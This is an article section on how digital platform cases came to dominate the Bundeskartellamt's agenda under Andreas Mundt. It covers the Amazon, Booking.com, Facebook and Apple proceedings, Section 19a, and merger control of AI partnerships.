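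The Bundeskartellamt brings foreign colleagues together at its International Conference on Competition. It scheduled the 23rd conference, the last of Mundt's presidency, for 11 to 13 March 2026 in Berlin. The agency also hosted the ICN's annual conference in Berlin in 2022.

The Bundeskartellamt and the French competition authority hold a Franco-German Competition Day, usually every two years. The tenth took place in Bonn on 20 November 2026, six weeks before Mundt's retirement. The closing speech, the Autorité de la concurrence's *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence* (2026), was in French, then English, with the tribute to Mundt in German. The speaker said it was hard to put into words how much the French authority and the international competition community owed to Mundt, and that he had given the Bundeskartellamt outstanding importance and visibility. The speaker also warned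 that independent authorities can all too easily disappear unless their leaders believe in their task. The speaker cited only one case, on Apple's tracking rules, as an example of what the two authorities had achieved by working together.

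## How digital markets came to dominate his agenda

The decision divisions had worked on digital platforms for thirteen years before the case on Apple's tracking rules. The French authority praised that case in Mundt's last weeks in office.

### Price parity clauses

The agency's first major platform cases concerned price parity clauses. Amazon required retailers on its marketplace to offer their products there at the lowest price they charged anywhere, including in their own online shops, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Amazon*. Retailers therefore could not charge less on a site that took a lower commission, so that site had little chance of winning buyers from Amazon. The agency ended its proceeding in November 2013, after Amazon agreed to drop the clause permanently.

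Hotel booking sites used similar clauses and resisted for longer. In December 2013 the agency prohibited HRS, a German booking site, from requiring hotels to give it their best price, and the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court upheld the decision in January 2015. Booking.com then adopted a narrower clause, which let hotels charge less on other booking sites but not on their own websites. The agency prohibited this clause too in December 2015, although the French, Italian and Swedish authorities had accepted it.

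The Düsseldorf court overturned the second prohibition in June 2019. It thought Booking.com could reasonably stop hotels from luring away guests who had found them through the site. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, sided with the agency in May 2021, more than five years after the agency's decision. It did so partly because Booking.com had kept growing without the clause.

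Cases could move much faster when a company agreed to change its practices. In 2018 the agency began examining Amazon's terms for marketplace sellers after many complaints. By July 2019 Amazon had agreed to accept more liability, to let sellers contest refunds and to stop requiring every dispute to go to a court in Luxembourg. It made some of these changes worldwide.

### The Facebook case

The agency opened its best-known digital case, against Facebook, in March 2016. To use Facebook, people had to accept that the company also collected data about them on WhatsApp, on Instagram and on outside websites and apps that used its tools, such as the "Like" button, and combined this data with their Facebook accounts.

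The 6th Decision Division treated this as an abuse of dominance. It found that Facebook dominated the German market for private social networks, with more than 95 per cent of daily users. Users paid nothing, but Parliament had clarified in 2017 that a free service can still form a market. The division treated excessive data collection as a form of exploitation, a view that ICN members later shared in their handbook on privacy. It judged how much data was too much by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires consent to be voluntary. In its view, consent was not voluntary if people had no comparable network to switch to.

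In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Facebook from combining users' data without their voluntary consent and required it to let users who refused stay on the network. It imposed no fine. Mundt called the order an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data. The phrase was loose, since the company kept all its services and could still combine the data of users who agreed. Facebook objected that the agency had underestimated competitors such as YouTube and Snapchat, and that data protection was a matter for other authorities.

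The Düsseldorf court suspended the order in August 2019. The judges thought that even a breach of data protection law would not in itself make Facebook's terms an abuse of dominance. They found that the agency had not shown that Facebook could impose the terms only because of its market power, and that users could decide for themselves whether to accept them.

In June 2020 the Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension, but it relied less on the GDPR than the agency had. It focused instead on users' lack of choice, reasoning that some would prefer a network that collected less data about them and that a company would probably offer one in a working market. Facebook made everyone accept the same extensive collection. This reasoning tied the case more firmly to competition law, because it did not depend on a breach of data protection rules.

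The Düsseldorf court, which still had to decide the main case, asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority may apply the GDPR. On 4 July 2023 the EU court answered that it may if this is necessary to establish an abuse, but that it must consult the data protection authorities and may not contradict their decisions. The court also held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's terms, but the company has to prove that they consented freely.

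The case ended in October 2024, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, withdrew its appeal and the 2019 decision became final. The agency took no further enforcement steps because Meta had given users more control over linking its services and over data from outside websites. The agency had won on the main principle, but the case had taken more than eight years.

### Section 19a

The Facebook and Booking.com disputes were still open when the 10th amendment to the GWB came into force on 19 January 2021 and introduced Section 19a. Under the ordinary rules, the agency has to define a market, then prove that a company dominates it and is abusing that position. While it does this, a large platform can use its data, money and users to expand into neighbouring markets where it is not yet dominant. Parliament wanted Section 19a to let the agency step in earlier.

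The procedure has two steps. First, the agency designates a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the company's dominance in individual markets, its financial strength, its activities in related markets, its access to data and how much other businesses depend on it. A designation lasts five years and prohibits nothing by itself.

In the second step, the agency can prohibit the company from practices listed in the statute. These include favouring its own services, tying products together, obstructing interoperability and combining users' data without giving them a real choice. The rule on combining data puts the theory of the Facebook case into law. The company can defend a practice as objectively justified, but it bears the burden of proof.

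Parliament also required companies to appeal directly to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling is final. This saves years and bypasses the Düsseldorf court, which had ruled against the agency in the Facebook and Booking.com cases.

The agency has designated five companies: Google's parent Alphabet in December 2021, Meta in May 2022, Amazon in July 2022, Apple in April 2023 and Microsoft in September 2024. Alphabet's designation expires around the start of 2027 unless the agency renews it.

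Amazon and Apple appealed their designations as companies of paramount significance for competition across markets. Both argued that the rule was written for platforms and did not fit them. Amazon said it was mainly an online retailer, and Apple said it mainly sold hardware. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) rejected Amazon's appeal on 23 April 2024, in its first ruling on such a designation (*Federal Court of Justice confirms Amazon’s paramount significance for competition across markets*, 2024). It rejected Apple's appeal on 18 March 2025.

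In both cases the court held that the agency need not prove actual harm at the first step, only that a company has the means to harm competition, according to *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, a review on Wolters Kluwer's competition blog. The court agreed with Apple that data that stays on a user's device, or that Apple stores only in encrypted form, does not count as data to which Apple has access, but it found that Apple had enough other data.

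Amazon still objects to Section 19a itself. It argues in a paper that the agency can intervene without proving an actual effect on the market, and that this blurs the line between abuse and legitimate competition, creates legal uncertainty and may hinder innovation. The designation rulings address only part of this objection, because a designation does not by itself restrict anything. Amazon notes that the court has hinted at an effects-based analysis for measures under the rule.

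The second step has mostly produced commitments, in which a company makes binding promises to change its conduct. In April 2025, after a complaint by the navigation company TomTom, Google agreed to offer carmakers its maps, app store and voice assistant separately instead of only as a bundle. It also agreed to let customers combine Google Maps services with competitors' maps. The commitments generally last eight years for the car services and ten for the maps services.

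### Overlap with the Digital Markets Act

The EU has its own law for the largest platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose main obligations have applied since March 2024. It gives designated "gatekeepers" a fixed list of duties for particular services. Some of these duties, such as the bans on price parity clauses and on combining personal data from different services without consent, resemble the agency's earlier cases. Only the European Commission can enforce the DMA with binding decisions. Section 19a imposes no automatic duties, but the agency can use it against services and practices that the DMA does not cover.

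The DMA bars EU countries from adding their own duties for gatekeepers, except under national competition rules. In the Amazon case, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024) held that Germany's rule on designation falls under this exception. The agency also tries to avoid duplicating the Commission's work. Its agreements with Google covered services outside the company's EU designation or went beyond what the DMA already required.

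### Amazon's price controls

On 5 February 2026 the agency prohibited the systems that Amazon used to control the prices of other sellers on its marketplace. Amazon competes with these sellers as a retailer. About 60 per cent of German online retail sales take place on amazon.de, and more than 200,000 other sellers account for around 60 per cent of the site's trading volume, according to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* (2026).

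Amazon's algorithms flagged prices as too high if they appeared to be errors, excessive, or uncompetitive with other online shops. Amazon removed the offers it took for errors and kept the other flagged offers out of the Buy Box, the prominent field through which most sales go. Sellers could not tell in advance where the limits were.

The Bundeskartellamt's concern dates back to the parity clause of 2013. If Amazon punishes sellers whose products are cheaper elsewhere, and matches the lowest prices in other shops, those shops gain little by cutting their prices. The agency warned of this in its preliminary assessment in June 2025. Amazon may now use price controls only in exceptional cases, mainly against unlawfully excessive prices, and must explain them to sellers.

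PPC Land describes Mundt as leading the enforcement action, but a division made this decision too. Mundt's role was to defend it. He suggested that Amazon could get lower prices by charging sellers lower fees.

Critics asked why a competition authority was making room for higher prices. Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet*, a commentary on the same blog, doubts that consumers will benefit and expects less competitive offers to appear more prominently. It also asks why the Commission left the matter to Germany, which leaves customers in the other 26 member states with no change. In the short term, some customers will click on a more expensive offer without comparing. The benefit depends on other shops competing harder, which would take longer and be more difficult to measure.

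The agency also ordered Amazon to hand over about 59 million euros, its first use of a power that Parliament had made easier to apply in 2023. The order is a disgorgement of profits, meant to take away what Amazon gained rather than to punish it, although the commentary calls it a fine. The law presumes a gain of at least 1 per cent of the domestic sales concerned. The agency can demand more because the conduct was still going on when it made the decision.

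Amazon appealed, arguing that the decision conflicts with EU competition law (Leaders League, *Amazon ordered to repay €59 million by German regulator*, 2026). The Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027, less than four weeks after Mundt's retirement (Schebitz, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*, 2026). The hearing should show how much evidence of harm the agency needs before it can prohibit a practice under Section 19a.

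### Apple's tracking rules

Apple introduced its App Tracking Transparency Framework in April 2021. App publishers must ask users for permission, through a prompt that Apple largely dictates, before they can recognise a device across different companies' apps to show personalised advertising. Apple does not show this prompt for its own advertising, which uses data from its own services, but asks for consent in a separate window.

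After complaints from media and advertising associations, the agency opened a case against Apple in June 2022. It accepted that Apple could protect privacy more strictly than the law requires. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), it objected that the prompt for other companies' apps steered users towards refusing, with a warning hand and the word "tracking", while Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. Many publishers also had to ask for consent twice, once under data protection law and once under Apple's rules. Apple may also have had a financial motive, because it often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of publishers' advertising revenue.

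The agency made Apple's commitments binding in August 2026. Apple must remove the hand and the word "tracking" from its request. Publishers can use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and they can combine the two requests in one prompt. A trustee will monitor the changes for seven years. Apple has four months from receiving the decision, so the deadline should fall in mid-December, shortly before Mundt leaves.

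The agency neither fined Apple nor found that it had broken the law. France's authority had fined the company 150 million euros over the same framework, and Italy's had fined it 98.6 million. Apple rejected the German assessment and pointed out that German data protection authorities considered its existing prompt clear, according to Cyprus Mail's *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (2026). The commitments cover only Germany, but the newspaper reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries.

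In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) accused the agency of weakening a protection that had worked well for users. Mundt replied to this kind of criticism when he announced the result, saying the agency wanted users to make a free and informed decision, not to have as many of them as possible consent. In the Facebook case, the agency had limited how much data Meta could collect, but now it made it easier for app publishers, including Meta, to ask for data. The two cases are consistent if the aim is a fair choice, but the new prompt will probably lead some users to agree to advertising they would have refused before.

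The German advertising federation ZAW (2026), one of the complainants, saw strengths and weaknesses in the decision and claimed that companies now had a substantial basis for suing Apple for damages. That seems too optimistic, because without a finding that Apple broke the law, the companies would still have to prove the breach in court.

The Amazon and Apple cases also show that Section 19a has sped up appeals more than investigations. The court dealt with each company's challenge to its designation in less than two years. But the agency took more than three years to decide on Amazon's price controls after it began examining them under Section 19a in November 2022, slightly longer than it had taken over Facebook under the old rules. The Apple case took four years.

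### Artificial intelligence and takeovers

When Mundt presented the agency's annual report in mid-2024, he called AI "an accelerant of the first order". He argued that the large platforms had so far been gatekeepers, through which other companies could still reach customers. With AI, that access might disappear, leaving closed ecosystems in which a company provides everything itself and consumers have less choice. Börsen-Zeitung's *AI as an accelerant for market concentration* reports that he supported this by saying that the chip designer Nvidia and the big technology companies accounted for two-thirds of worldwide investment in AI.

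The figure shows who can afford to compete, but not that their services will shut others out. Mundt presented the closed ecosystem as a risk and said authorities were still "on a learning curve", with no proceedings on the matter anywhere. He saw no need for new powers against abuse in this field.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp for 19 billion dollars in 2014, WhatsApp's revenue was too low for the deal to need merger approval in Germany. In response, Parliament added a threshold based on transaction value in 2017. It covers takeovers worth more than 400 million euros if the company being bought has substantial operations in Germany.

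In November 2023 the Bundeskartellamt concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was not subject to German merger control. The agency found that Microsoft had gained a competitively significant influence over OpenAI by investing 1 billion dollars in 2019, but that OpenAI did not have substantial operations in Germany at the time. Mundt said the agency would look again if Microsoft's influence grew. A year later, the agency found that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI company, amounted to a merger, but it again had no jurisdiction because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

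The 12th amendment would widen the threshold to include companies likely to have substantial operations in Germany in future, generally within two years. The German government wants to catch "killer acquisitions", in which an established company buys a potential rival early on. To limit the paperwork, companies could send the agency a short notice instead of a full notification. If the agency did not ask for more within two weeks, the deal would count as cleared.

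The new test probably would not have covered Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019. The agency would have had to predict then that OpenAI would be doing substantial business in Germany by 2021, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. The test should work better for companies that already have a product and are about to enter the German market.

### How far digital cases dominated

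Digital markets dominated Mundt's public statements and the changes in the law more than they dominated the agency's workload. In its comments on the Bundeskartellamt's (2025) biennial report for 2023 and 2024, the federal government called the digital economy a focus of the agency's work, as in earlier periods, and named generative AI as another central subject. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier*, the annual report of June 2026 gave prominence to proceedings against Amazon, Apple, Google, the Chinese shopping platform Temu and the telecoms company Vodafone. It also covered companies that pool data to train AI models.

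Digital cases make up a small part of the Bundeskartellamt's caseload by number. In 2024 Mundt counted seven ongoing proceedings against large digital companies. The agency receives about 900 merger notifications a year, most of which have nothing to do with platforms, and the one merger it prohibited in 2025 concerned slaughterhouses. These figures understate the effort digital cases require, because a single case against Amazon takes far more work than a routine merger. It is unclear how many of the agency's staff work on digital cases.

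The agency's division of work suggests specialisation rather than a takeover by digital cases. Since May 2025 the 7th Decision Division has been responsible for information technology, including cloud computing, AI and app stores (Bundeskartellamt, 2025). It is one of nine sector divisions, although others also handle platform cases. Separate divisions handle cartels, so the low point of 2023, when the agency imposed only 2.8 million euros in fines, is weak evidence that digital cases drew staff away from cartel work. Mundt blamed the pandemic, when the agency could hardly carry out searches.

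In Mundt's last year in office, digital markets again shared attention with older subjects. When he presented the 2026 annual report, energy prices and the fuel rebate were on the agenda alongside the digital economy, and Rudolf's (2026) headline, *Öffentliche Vergabe unter der Lupe*, was about public procurement.
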